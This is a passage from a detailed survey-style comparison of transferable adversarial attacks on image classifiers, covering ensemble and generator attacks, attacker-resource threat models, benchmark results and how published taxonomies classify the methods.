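That advice doesn't follow directly from the split, because the variance is over the whole population, which the attacker doesn't choose. A higher average loss also doesn't always mean that the attack fools more models. Suppose the correct output is 1 and any negative output is an error. If two models both output −0.5, the attack fools both, and the average squared error is 2.25. If they output 0.5 and −1.5, the average prediction is the same but the variance adds 1, so the average error rises to 3.25 even though the attack now fools only one of them.

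The main result is an upper bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$TE(z) \leq 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N} \ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\, H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of substitutes and $\beta$ is the largest possible loss. $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures the complexity of the ensemble. For simple feed-forward networks, it is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where the constant depends on the size of the inputs and weights. $H_\alpha$ measures how strongly the substitutes depend on each other, where $\alpha$ can be any number above 1 and $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The bound is therefore smaller when there are many simple, independent substitutes. Quadrupling the number of substitutes halves the bound if nothing else changes.

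For ensembles of ordinary size, though, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds $\beta$, the largest value the transferability error can take. Even with fully independent substitutes ($H_\alpha = 1$), the second term alone is above $\beta$ at 95% confidence when the attacker has fewer than 92 of them. The bound can be used to identify which changes should help, but not to estimate how much they help with four models.

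The theory also requires an attack that finds the best possible image for the ensemble and a loss that is bounded, whereas ordinary cross-entropy is unbounded. Yao and colleagues extend the theory to victims from a different population by redefining the space of models, but an attacker can't use it to work out how much a ResNet reveals about a transformer.

Their experiments support adding models more clearly than increasing diversity. They trained 54 small networks on each of three datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used up to 18 of them at once to attack a ResNet-18. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of models rose. On CIFAR-10, the variance sometimes fell as the ensemble grew, but it was only about a hundredth the size of the vulnerability term, so the drop hardly mattered.

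### Several networks or several versions of one

Training several networks independently takes a lot of compute, so some attacks make an ensemble from a single network. Ghost Networks randomly switches off units throughout the substitute model (dropout) and randomly perturbs its skip connections. Each set of random changes produces a slightly different network, or "ghost". LGV and MoreBayesian get their variants from fine-tuning instead.

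The theory suggests such variants should help an attack less than the same number of independent networks, because they all come from one set of weights. But they take little compute to create, so the attacker can use far more of them.

Researchers classify these attacks differently. Wang and colleagues count all three as ensemble attacks. Zheng and colleagues, in BlackboxBench, call them "model tuning" and reserve "model fusion" for attacks on several fully trained models. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* lists only attacks on separate models, including SVRE, in its ensemble category. Yao and colleagues mention MoreBayesian among ensemble attacks, LGV among gradient-based methods and SVRE in both groups.

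Each label implies a different way of counting cost:

- **Integration** counts the models used at each step. An attack on four networks needs four gradients per step and has to keep all four networks available. LGV needs only one gradient per step, about a quarter of the computation, while MoreBayesian loses much of this advantage by using several samples.
- **Training** counts data and preparation. On this view, the natural rivals of LGV and MoreBayesian are other fine-tuning methods such as DRA. Training four networks from scratch would cost more still, but an attacker can usually download them.
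- **Augmentation** counts altered copies. Ghost Networks need no training or data, and each ghost is a random alteration of the model, just as DI makes random alterations of the image. An attack that averages over ten ghosts per step should therefore face DI with ten copies.

Ghost Networks fit best under augmentation. They are close in principle to FAUG, which adds random noise to the features, though Wang and colleagues class FAUG as model-related. LGV and MoreBayesian are harder to place because they train first and integrate afterwards. About half of LGV's gain on VGG-19 came from using its snapshots separately, so classing it as training or integration alone leaves out about half of the gain.

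### The 2026 ensemble scores

Wang and colleagues state that every ensemble attack in their benchmark used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as substitutes. Their published averages cover thirteen models and defences, including these four, but the last column excludes them.

| Attack | ViT | Swin | HGD | Published average | Average of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 32.2% | 65.3% | 63.0% | 66.8% | 52.2% |
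| Ghost Networks | 18.2% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 43.9% | 30.1% |
| CWA | 23.9% | 49.9% | 42.7% | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| LGV | 28.0% | 55.9% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| SVRE | 31.5% | 67.4% | 58.6% | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 33.0% | 68.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| AdaEA | 32.1% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| MoreBayesian | 53.7% | 82.1% | 90.8% | 74.1% | 63.0% |

HGD is a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it. SMER attacks the substitutes one at a time and uses reinforcement learning to set their weights.

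Leaving out the four substitutes increases MoreBayesian's lead over plain averaging from about 7 points to 11. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods with adaptive weights or gradient corrections outperform equal weighting, citing SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER, but their scores contradict this. Without the substitutes, SVRE, CWA and SMER do worse than plain averaging, and AdaEA leads it by less than half a point. AdaEA's large advantage over SVRE on CIFAR-10 shrinks to about one point in this comparison.

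CWA's low score in the benchmark is consistent with Chen and colleagues' test on four ResNets. In both, the substitutes were all ordinary convolutional networks, and simpler attacks worked better than CWA against transformers. CWA would probably do better if the substitutes included a robust model or a transformer.

The 2026 benchmark may understate SMER's performance because its default back-end is MI alone. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) found that SMER's success rises sharply when the attack adds DI to MI.

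A more basic problem with the Ghost Networks result is that the attack seems to have used only ResNet-50. It fools ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but Inception-v3 only 51.6%, while plain averaging fools both more than 99% of the time. If the attack did use only ResNet-50, it should be compared with MI on ResNet-50. Ghost Networks then show a modest gain instead of a heavy loss, averaging 39.2% on the twelve other models and defences, where MI averages 33.1%. The Swin score is also suspicious, because Ghost Networks reach only 9.9% there and MI reaches 28.1%, although Ghost Networks beat MI on all the other undefended victims.

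LGV may also have had only one base network, since it fools Inception-v3 80.6% of the time and ResNet-50 91.4%. MoreBayesian scores above 96% on all four networks, so it could have started from one network or several. If it started from one, it beat an ensemble of four independently trained networks. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of Ghost Networks to a lack of diversity among variants of one model, but this is hard to judge without knowing which substitutes were used.

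A single network can also produce a strong attack. DRA, which uses one fine-tuned ResNet-50, averages 82.2% on the same nine models and defences, well above every attack in the table.

### Combining ensembles with input augmentation

Zheng and colleagues tested how well attacks from different categories work together. They ran 98 compatible pairs drawn from 15 attacks in the untargeted setting, with a limit on how much each colour value could change. Pairs usually beat the individual attacks. Pairs that included SIA, the input augmentation that transforms blocks of the image separately, were mostly the strongest, with an average success rate of 75.1%.

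The best pair combined SIA with plain logit averaging and reached 78.5%, followed by SIA with CWA at 77.1%. As in the 2026 benchmark, the simpler ensemble did better. SIA worked less well with the model tuning methods LGV and MoreBayesian, although model tuning was the strongest category when Zheng and colleagues tested attacks individually.

One proposed explanation is that SIA distorts images so heavily that they look less natural to networks sampled around one set of weights than to fully trained ones. That can't be true of every strong augmentation, since LGV and MoreBayesian both improved on TA-Bench's back-end of four augmentations. A simpler explanation is that logit averaging gives SIA several separately trained networks, while LGV and MoreBayesian give it many versions of one. Running SIA on LGV snapshots of every network in the ensemble would show whether the variants are incompatible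 with SIA or just come from too few networks.

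## Grouping by what the attacker needs: data, queries and trained generators

Wang and colleagues classify both LGV and attacks that use several downloaded networks as ensemble attacks, although only LGV needs training images. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues instead sort attacks by the resources they require, and cover query attacks as well as transfer attacks.

### The four dimensions

| Dimension | Levels, from the weakest attacker to the strongest |
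|---|---|
| Queries | none; unlimited or limited queries before the final image |
| What the victim's interface returns | the label; scores for the top few classes; scores for all classes |
| Quality of the attacker's starting data | no overlap with the victim's training data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of that data | too little to train a useful model; enough |

Quality refers to distributions, so two datasets overlap completely if their photographs come from the same source and have the same labels, even if the photographs themselves differ. Quantity has no fixed threshold, but Suya and colleagues suggest that an attacker might call a dataset sufficient if a classifier trained on it comes within a chosen percentage of the victim's accuracy.

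Many commercial services return scores for only a few classes. Google's image service, for example, has tens of thousands of labels, and customers have little use for a score on each. Even a single score helps an attacker more than a label alone, because it shows whether a change to the image lowered the victim model's confidence.

Pretrained models complicate the scheme because an attacker who downloads one benefits from training data they never see. Suya and colleagues treat such an attacker as having no data, but set the quality level by the model's training data. An attacker who runs I-FGSM on a downloaded ImageNet classifier to fool another ImageNet classifier therefore has complete overlap and insufficient quantity.

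### Where the 164 attacks fall

The survey covers 164 attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023. The attacker either can't query the victim or gets one of three kinds of feedback, which makes four levels of access. Combining these with three levels of data quality and two of data quantity gives 24 categories. Suya and colleagues found no attacks for 12 of them.

Only one attack was designed for victims that return scores for just a few classes. No attack assumed that the attacker has plenty of data with only partial or no overlap with the victim's training data, which Suya and colleagues consider perhaps the most realistic case. For example, someone attacking a medical classifier could easily get ImageNet but not the hospital's scans.

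The sorting rules partly explain this second gap. According to Wang and colleagues, the generator attack CDA can learn from paintings or cartoons and then attack classifiers of photographs, which looks like plentiful data without overlap. Suya and colleagues list CDA under insufficient data because they reason that attacks with a ready-trained substitute use no further data. But training a generator requires images, so CDA seems to belong in one of the empty cells.

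### Rankings that changed with the assumptions

ODS-RGF is a query attack that uses four substitute models to choose the directions in which it probes the victim. In its original evaluation, it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, a random search that uses no substitute. Suya and colleagues built a simple hybrid that gives Square Attack the same four models. It first crafts adversarial images on the substitutes, then runs Square Attack only on the images that fail to transfer.

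| Attack | Uses the substitutes | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid | yes | 100% | 117 |

The hybrid needs less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries. The original comparison mostly showed that substitutes are useful and gave little evidence of whether ODS-RGF uses them well.

More information doesn't guarantee a stronger attack either. In a second experiment, Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries on a victim that returns only the top class and that class's score. An attacker who starts from the original image can't see the target class's score, so these attacks start from an image of the target class and move it towards the original while the victim keeps returning the target label. Their version of Square Attack, adapted to work this way, clearly beat the only existing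 attack for this setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better still for most of the test.

The ranking of transfer attacks can depend on whether they are compared after equal numbers of steps or equal running time. Papers usually give every attack the same number of steps, although a step of one attack can take much longer than a step of another. In a targeted test on DenseNet-201, SMI-FGSM, which uses gradients from different regions of the image, was slightly ahead of MI combined with DI after equal numbers of steps. But MI-DI runs almost twice as fast, and it was ahead when both attacks had 30 minutes per batch of five images. With enough steps, MI-DI's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than Admix needed for 40 steps.

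Comparing attacks at equal time makes sense from an attacker's point of view, but the results depend on hardware and code, and this test used only 100 images. The attacker also still has to decide when to stop, and without queries cannot detect when success peaks. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell, while the loss on the substitutes kept rising.

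### The technique categories on these dimensions

Nearly all the methods in the technique classifications need no queries and assume complete overlap. They differ mainly in quantity.

| What the attacker has | Methods |
|---|---|
| Downloaded models only | MI, DI, VT, FIA, NAA, SGM, LinBP, plain ensembles |
| A few suitable images | attacks on shallow substitutes trained from scratch |
| Enough data to train a deep network | RFA, and generators such as GAP |

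DRA, LGV and MoreBayesian, which the survey doesn't cover, would be grouped with RFA because they fine-tune on labelled ImageNet images. The scheme therefore separates gradient computation from substitute model training roughly as TA-Bench does, but it puts momentum, input augmentation and feature-loss methods in one group. DI and FIA can be compared directly, since anyone who can run one can run the other. A comparison of either with DRA should mention that DRA also needs training data.

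However, the placement depends on how the attacker gets the model. Springer and colleagues downloaded their robust networks, which would move RFA to the first row. IAA's placement is also doubtful, because it uses images to search for its settings, but Suya and colleagues list it with attacks on downloaded models. The substitutes that Papernot and colleagues trained on the victim's answers fall outside the table because they require queries.

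### How realistic the victim's training data is

Li and colleagues chose their threat model because almost all recent papers use it. They cite two exceptions, both of which train substitutes on very little data. Suya and colleagues think commercial services are best matched by a setting in which the attacker's and victim's training data do not overlap. Partial overlap fits a victim whose private training set includes some public images. Suya and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reducing the overlap substantially weakened transfer.

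Zhao and colleagues tested attacks on a real service, Google Cloud Vision. They sent it 100 altered images per attack, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted an attack as successful if the top label changed. Plain iterative attacks (PGD) succeeded 55% of the time, DI 65% and IAA, the best iterative attack, 79%. Transfer evidently doesn't require the victim's training data, but the choice of technique may matter less without it. DI beat PGD by 16 to 26 points on the four undefended ImageNet victims but by only 10 here, and that 10-point gap is within sampling error for 100 images.

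The success criterion is also lenient because, with so many labels, a switch from one dog breed to another, or even from "dog" to "puppy", would count. Testing random noise of the same size would show how often labels change without an attack, but Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

### How a generator attack works

An iterative attack adjusts the pixels of one image. A generator attack adjusts the weights of a network, the generator $G$, which can afterwards perturb any image in one forward pass. In the simplest version, the attacker looks for generator weights $\theta$ that maximise

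$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\left(f'(\text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(G_\theta(x))),\, y\right)\right]$$

In each training step, the attacker passes a batch of clean images through the generator, clips the results to the budget and feeds them to the substitute. The attacker then backpropagates the substitute's loss through the substitute to update the generator's weights, keeping the substitute's own weights fixed. Papers often call the substitute a "discriminator", a term from generative adversarial networks (GANs), although a GAN's discriminator is trained alongside the generator.

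Because clipping comes after the generator, the attacker can change the budget without retraining. If the generator outputs changes of 40, 12 and −5 levels for three colour values, a budget of 16 clips them to 16, 12 and −5, and a budget of 8 clips them to 8, 8 and −5. The smaller budget changes the pattern as well as its strength, and the generator is not adjusted to compensate.

Generators are usually trained with a perturbation bound of 10/255. Zhao and colleagues trained GAP, the earliest of these attacks in their benchmark, with bounds from 4/255 to 32/255. At a test budget of 16/255, the choice of training bound changed GAP's success rate by about 25 points. Training bounds of 8/255 to 16/255 worked best at every test budget, although one would expect the best training bound to match the test budget. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why.

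A trained generator needs only one forward pass to attack an image, while TA-Bench's iterative attacks need 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the substitute. But the attacker first has to collect images and train the generator. If training took ten hours and an iterative attack took two seconds per image, the generator would save time only after about 18,000 images. A generator also suits an attacker who has to alter images immediately, as in live video.

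### GAP, CDA, GAPF and BIA

The main generator attacks differ mostly in their training loss.

| Attack | Year | What the generator learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 2018 | raise the substitute's ordinary cross-entropy loss |
| CDA | 2019 | widen the gap between the outputs for the clean and altered image |
| GAPF, also called LTP | 2021 | move the features of a middle layer away from the clean ones |
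| BIA | 2022 | disturb features that should be useful across datasets |

CDA's "relativistic" loss takes the clean image into account. Suppose the substitute gives the true class a probability of 0.3 on two altered images, down from 0.9 for one and 0.4 for the other. Cross-entropy is the same for both, while CDA's loss rates the drop from 0.9 as the larger success.

Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues call the method in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* GAPF, while Wang and colleagues call it LTP and also refer to CDA as "CDTP". BIA compresses the features by pooling across channels, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is why it does worse than GAPF. BIA also has an optional module that randomly changes the normalisation to imitate other training data.

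Whether feature losses (GAPF and BIA) or output losses (GAP and CDA) work better depends on the perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues conclude that feature losses are better, and their results support this at 8/255, but at 16/255 CDA beats BIA on all four undefended victim models and beats GAPF on ViT.

GAPF's loss is close to the plain feature distance that NRDM maximises, and NRDM does poorly as an iterative attack. On the nine TA-Bench victims other than ResNet-50, average accuracy is 82.19% under NRDM and 57.99% under GAPF. GAPF uses a larger substitute, ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points. A generator must produce perturbations that work on many images, which may keep it from exploiting quirks of the substitute that affect only one image.

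In the 2026 benchmark, the older generators CDA and LTP still have the highest success rates among generator-based attacks on ordinary convolutional networks. The newer DSVA, which trains its generator on features from two self-supervised vision transformers, has more consistent results across architectures and defences.

### Why the technique schemes keep generators apart

Like TA-Bench and the 2026 benchmark, Zhao and colleagues and the list of techniques in *SoK* put generators in a separate category. A trained generator has no attack loop, so it can't use momentum at attack time. Li and colleagues point out that it also can't directly use their combined back-end.

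Generator attacks also produce distinctive images. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of 24 attacks had produced an image. It was right 60.43% of the time overall and every time on images from generator attacks. Generators tend to add nearly the same pattern to every image, and that pattern reflects the substitute model's classes. For example, victim models classified almost all of CDA's images as "harp".

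Defences also affect generator-based attacks and DI differently. NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations, reduces GAP's success rate to 2.0% and GAPF's to 14.3%, while DI still reaches 81.4%. For some attacks the pattern reverses under DiffPure, where CDA succeeds 62.0% of the time and DI 16.1%. Zhao and colleagues explain that NRP learned from smooth, large-scale patterns, which generators produce, while DiffPure removes fine noise.

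Putting generators in their own category hides what they share with other attacks. GAPF and BIA use feature losses, and TTP, a targeted generator, uses input augmentation during training. A developer could compare an output loss with a feature loss within the generator category, as Zhao and colleagues do, and then check whether the same difference appears in iterative attacks.

Some attacks are hard to place in this category. Wang and colleagues include DiffAttack, which alters an image's representation inside a diffusion model (a type of image generator), but their description doesn't mention training a new generator. If DiffAttack runs a new search for every image, it differs from the other attacks in the category, which train a generator first and then attack each image with a fast forward pass.

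### Why two benchmarks disagree about generators

In TA-Bench, the best generator, GAPF, is clearly weaker than the combined back-end of four augmentations and momentum. Victim models average 52.91% accuracy under GAPF and 31.14% under the combined back-end. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, however, generators are the strongest category overall. GAPF succeeds more than 99% of the time on three convolutional victim models and 94% of the time on Google Cloud Vision.

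Much of the conflict comes from which methods the generators are compared with. Zhao and colleagues compare them with single techniques, and GAPF beats most of those in TA-Bench as well. On the nine victims other than ResNet-50, GAPF lowers accuracy to 57.99%, while FIA, the best gradient-computation method with ResNet-50 and plain I-FGSM, lowers it to 68.48%. Only RFA (47.49%) and DRA (48.55%) lower it further than GAPF.

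Those single techniques use ResNet-50 as the substitute, while GAPF uses ResNet-152. This probably has little effect on the results, because switching from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 improves the combined back-end by only 1.4 points on the same nine victims. Zhao and colleagues' comparison has the same mismatch. They name ResNet-50 as the substitute for their main results, but their settings list ResNet-152 for every generator except TTP.

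The perturbation budget matters more. TA-Bench uses 8/255. Zhao and colleagues use 16/255 in their main test and repeat the test at 8/255 in their appendix. The table gives success rates at both budgets.

| Attack | DenseNet-121, 16 | DenseNet-121, 8 | Inception-v3, 16 | Inception-v3, 8 | ViT, 16 | ViT, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 53.9% | 43.6% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| DI | 99.0% | 91.6% | 69.8% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 20.7% |
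| FIA | 97.5% | 84.1% | 88.4% | 58.4% | 61.8% | 26.2% |
| RFA | 99.1% | 92.9% | 89.2% | 73.1% | 63.1% | 41.6% |
| GAP | 82.1% | 39.4% | 65.1% | 32.0% | 34.8% | 14.7% |
| CDA | 99.2% | 45.4% | 97.8% | 34.4% | 82.1% | 15.9% |
| GAPF | 99.6% | 93.5% | 99.2% | 49.2% | 72.5% | 22.9% |
| BIA | 97.1% | 72.3% | 88.2% | 41.6% | 50.3% | 18.7% |

Halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 weakens generators far more than it weakens most iterative attacks. CDA falls below even PGD on DenseNet-121. GAPF stays ahead on that model but loses to FIA and RFA on Inception-v3 and ViT. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their main findings, but generators no longer lead as a category.

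The choice of victims also puts generators at a disadvantage in TA-Bench. The next table splits Li and colleagues' results into ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3, and the seven newer networks, most of them transformers. The values are the victims' accuracies, so lower values mean stronger attacks.

| Attack from ResNet-152 | Three older networks | Seven newer networks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
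| Combined back-end | 6.82% | 41.57% | 31.14% |
| GAPF | 9.33% | 71.59% | 52.91% |
| BIA | 26.27% | 86.23% | 68.24% |
| CDA | 41.31% | 82.24% | 69.96% |
| TTP | 45.07% | 92.00% | 77.92% |
| C-GSP | 55.61% | 90.76% | 80.21% |

GAPF trails the combined back-end by only 2.5 points on the older networks but by 30 on the newer ones. Zhao and colleagues' tests on undefended victims are unlikely to reveal this weakness in generators, because they include only one transformer.

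The one real disagreement left is GAPF's success rate against Inception v3 at 8/255, which is 85.44% in TA-Bench but only 49.2% in Zhao and colleagues' test. Neither the budget nor the choice of attacks compared can explain this gap. The two benchmarks prepare images differently and may have used differently trained generators. A good first check would be to run one benchmark's GAPF images through the other's Inception model.

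The 94% on Google Cloud Vision doesn't contradict TA-Bench, since nobody ran the combined back-end on that service. GAPF's 15-point lead over IAA is probably too large to be chance, but it applies only at the 16/255 cap. The changes generators make to images are also easier to notice. In a study with ten graduate students, Zhao and colleagues found that generator attacks produced the worst-looking images. GAPF's average squared change to the pixels is almost twice PGD's, although both stay within the same cap. But the size of the change can't fully explain GAPF's success, because MI changes the pixels slightly more and transfers much less well.

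The combined back-end is better for an attacker with limited compute and only a few images. GAPF suits an attacker who has many images and is targeting older convolutional networks, where it is almost as strong and needs far less compute per image. A generator trained through the same four augmentations might narrow the gap on transformers, but neither benchmark includes one.

### Goal and scenario

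Wang and colleagues divide attacks into untargeted and targeted before sorting them by technique. Zhao and colleagues argue for treating the two goals separately because an untargeted attack can exploit a classifier's sensitivity to small changes, while a targeted one has to imitate the target class. Rankings can also change with the goal. In Zhao and colleagues' targeted tests, MI and NI never reached 3% success, while pre-gradient PI averaged 9.4%, a much larger relative lead than in untargeted tests.

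Most methods can be used for targeted or untargeted attacks by changing the loss, so the goal usually depends on the test rather than the method. Some generators are exceptions. TTP trains a separate generator for each target class, so covering all of ImageNet would take 1,000 generators, while C-GSP uses one network that takes the target class as an input. Both come last in TA-Bench, but that test is untargeted and doesn't measure whether the victim model predicts the target class.

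Another grouping is by how the substitute differs from the victim. In a cross-model attack, only the architecture differs. In a cross-dataset attack, the training images also differ, and often the labels. In a cross-domain attack, the two models are trained on different kinds of images, such as paintings and photographs. This grouping roughly matches the quality dimension of *SoK*, with cross-model attacks at complete overlap and cross-domain attacks at none.

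For generators, "cross-domain" is ambiguous because the generator, the substitute and the victim can each have different training data. CDA's generator can be trained on paintings, but in the benchmarks its substitute and victims all classify ImageNet photographs. BIA is meant for the harder problem of attacking victims that work in another domain. Li and colleagues found that BIA's two optional modules weakened it, raising victim accuracy from 68.24% to 71.65% and 72.69%. But all ten victims were ImageNet classifiers, so the test doesn't show whether the modules help in unfamiliar domains.

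## The published classifications side by side

At least six published schemes sort transfer attacks by technique. The table lists each scheme's categories and its stated rule for assigning methods to them.

| Scheme | Categories | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| TA-Bench (2023) | input augmentation and optimiser; gradient computation; substitute model training; generative modelling | the method's main innovation, applied "roughly" |
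| Gu and colleagues (2023) | optimisation-based: data augmentation, optimisation technique, loss objective, model component; generation-based: unconditional, class-conditional | whether a generative model makes the perturbation, then which part of the attack changes |
| BlackboxBench (2023) | data; optimisation; feature; model (tuning or fusion) | the perspective from which the method improves I-FGSM |
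| TAA-Bench (2024) | generative architecture; semantic similarity; gradient editing; target modification; ensemble approach | none beyond "different perspectives" |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | gradient stabilisation; input augmentation; feature disruption; surrogate refinement; generative modelling | the key contribution claimed in the original paper |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | gradient-based; input transformation; advanced objective; generation-based; model-related; ensemble-based | methodology |

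The TAA-Bench scheme comes from *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. Its "semantic similarity" category covers attacks, such as DI, that use altered but related versions of an image, and its "target modification" category mostly covers feature attacks.

Other papers use shorter lists. Wang, Yao and colleagues, who proposed FAUG, divide earlier work into input transformations (data augmentation), ensembles (model integration), feature-based attacks and "advanced gradient" attacks (optimisation). Of the six schemes, BlackboxBench is closest to this one, but its model category also includes fine-tuned substitutes, which don't clearly fit any of the four headings. Wang, Mo and colleagues also use four categories, including one for "parameter-related" attacks. *Beyond Boundaries* (2023), a survey that also covers attacks such as data poisoning and model stealing, organises the methods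 for improving transfer around data augmentation and optimisation. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) uses nearly the same headings as Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, but omits the one for generators.

### The same words for different categories

Four of the six schemes have a category with "gradient" in its name, but these categories don't all contain the same attacks. Momentum belongs to gradient editing in TAA-Bench, gradient stabilisation in Zhao and colleagues' scheme and the gradient-based class in the 2026 benchmark, but not to gradient computation in TA-Bench. SGM belongs to gradient computation in TA-Bench, but counts as a change to the model in Zhao and colleagues' scheme and the 2026 benchmark.

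"Optimisation" is just as ambiguous. Gu and colleagues use "optimisation-based" for every attack that searches for a perturbation image by image. Within that group, their "optimisation technique" category includes momentum and variance tuning. The optimisation category in BlackboxBench includes both of these, along with SGM and LinBP. The "optimiser" in TA-Bench includes momentum but not variance tuning.

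Some of these differences come from how the authors write down an attack. Zheng and colleagues derive the categories of BlackboxBench from a general formula:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \mathcal{M}_{f'' \in \mathcal{F}} \left[ L\left(f''(T(x^{adv})),\, y;\, I\right) \right]$$

Methods in the data category change $T$, the transformation of the image. Those in the feature category change the loss $L$, using extra information $I$ such as FIA's weights. Model tuning replaces the substitute with a refined network $f''$ or a set of networks $\mathcal{F}$, and model fusion changes $\mathcal{M}$, the rule for combining networks. The optimisation category has no symbol of its own because it concerns how the attack carries out the maximisation.

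This explains why Zheng and colleagues can classify SGM and LinBP under optimisation. Both methods change the gradients that the attack follows without changing the network's predictions. Zhao and colleagues instead describe the two as attacks on a refined model. The earlier two-pixel example gives some support to Zheng and colleagues' choice, because no single model with a continuous loss had SGM's gradient everywhere.

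However, the formula doesn't determine the category of every attack. Zheng and colleagues put PGD in the data category, although its distinctive feature is a random starting point rather than a transformation of the image before each gradient computation.

### Where ten methods go

The table shows how five of the schemes classify ten methods. A dash means the authors do not classify the method. TAA-Bench is missing because it classifies only one of the ten, FIA, which it lists under target modification.

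| Method | TA-Bench | Zhao and colleagues | BlackboxBench | Gu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT | gradient computation | input augmentation | optimisation | optimisation technique | gradient-based |
| IR | gradient computation | – | – | model component | objective |
| TAIG | gradient computation | – | – | data augmentation | objective |
| SGM | gradient computation | surrogate refinement | optimisation | model component | model-related |
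| LinBP | gradient computation | surrogate refinement | optimisation | model component | model-related |
| FIA | gradient computation | feature disruption | feature | model component | objective |
| DRA | substitute training | – | model (tuning) | – | model-related |
| LGV | substitute training | – | model (tuning) | optimisation technique and model component | ensemble |
| MoreBayesian | substitute training | – | model (tuning) | loss objective and model component | ensemble |
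| Ghost Networks | – | – | model (tuning) | – | ensemble |

Category names make some schemes look more different than they are, so it is more useful to compare which methods they group together. TA-Bench and BlackboxBench both classify seven of the ten methods. For 18 of the 21 possible pairs of these methods, they agree on whether the two belong in the same category. The three disagreements all involve FIA, which BlackboxBench puts in a separate category.

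TA-Bench and the 2026 benchmark differ much more. They have nine methods in common, and TA-Bench puts 18 pairs of these in the same category. The 2026 benchmark keeps only five of those pairs together. It also groups DRA with SGM and LinBP, while TA-Bench separates DRA from both. The difference is partly due to the number of categories, since the 2026 benchmark has six and TA-Bench has four, and a scheme with more categories will usually split more groups. But grouping DRA with SGM instead of LGV is a disagreement about which methods are alike.

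SGM and LinBP share a category in all five schemes. Of the widely tested methods, VT is the one classified least consistently. It is placed under gradient computation, input augmentation or optimisation, so authors using different schemes would compare it with SGM, DI or momentum respectively.

### Are the categories disjoint?

Zhao and colleagues describe their categories as generally disjoint because they assign each attack by the main contribution its inventors claimed. Under this rule, an attack with one claimed main contribution would get a single label in almost any list of categories, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that attacks in different categories work for different reasons.

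Zhao and colleagues don't seem to follow the rule for variance tuning (VT). Wang and He presented VT as a way to stabilise the gradient, which would put it under gradient stabilisation. Zhao and colleagues put it under input augmentation and list random noise among the image transformations. Their choice fits TA-Bench's finding that plain averaging over noisy copies beats VT, but it is based on how the attack works rather than on what Wang and He claimed.

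Classifying an attack by claims about why it works can go wrong, as IR shows. Wang and colleagues list IR as an advanced objective, in line with the interaction penalty that its inventors credited, but TA-Bench's patch-dropping baseline did better without that penalty. If IR works because it drops patches, it is most comparable to input augmentations. An incorrect explanation doesn't always affect the category, though. Researchers disagree about whether LinBP works because it is linear or because it lets more gradient through, but under either explanation it is a change to the backward pass.

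Many papers also introduce more than one technique. The paper that introduced NI, for example, also introduced SI. Zhao and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and the 2026 benchmark separate the two, while TAA-Bench lists the combination, SI-NI-FGSM, under semantic similarity. Zheng and colleagues also split the work on Ghost Networks, putting the altered networks under model tuning and the "longitudinal ensemble", a method for attacking several networks in turn, under model fusion.

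An attack is harder to classify when it combines an input transformation with a model-related technique. LLTA randomly resizes and pads the image, as DI does, and also varies the decay factors on skip connections, a technique related to SGM. Wang and colleagues put the whole attack in the model-related class. They also put PNA and PatchOut, which they test together, in that class, although PatchOut drops patches of the perturbation and so resembles the baseline for IR.

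Zhao and colleagues address this problem by running each attack with only its core technique, even if its inventors normally combine it with others. This makes comparisons within a category cleaner, but the results apply to a reduced version of the attack. For example, Admix normally includes SI's scaling. If Zhao and colleagues removed it, that could help explain why Admix does worse than SI in their test (86.7% against 93.8% on DenseNet-121) but better in the 2026 benchmark.

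Other authors allow a method to belong to several categories. Gu and colleagues discuss MoreBayesian under both loss objectives and ensembles of models, and they list one paper on targeted attacks under both optimisation technique and loss objective. TAA-Bench puts GE-AdvGAN, a generator trained with edited gradients, under both generative architecture and gradient editing. FSPS, which searches in the frequency domain from stationary points of the loss, also appears in two categories. In *SoK*, Suya and colleagues use most of Zhao and colleagues' terms but cite five papers under more than one technique, including one under three.

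Even the main division between optimisation-based and generation-based attacks has exceptions. Gu and colleagues define optimisation-based attacks as ones that do not introduce or train additional models, yet they include LGV and MoreBayesian, which both fine-tune networks. They also include an attack on face recognition that uses a pretrained image generator but runs a new search for a suitable input to it for each adversarial patch.

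### MIG and TAIG: one idea in separate classes

Two attacks can also share an idea and end up in different categories of the same scheme. TAIG and MIG both use integrated gradients, a method for explaining which pixels influenced a prediction. For a black reference image, the integrated gradient of pixel $i$ is

$$IG_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}(a x)\, da$$

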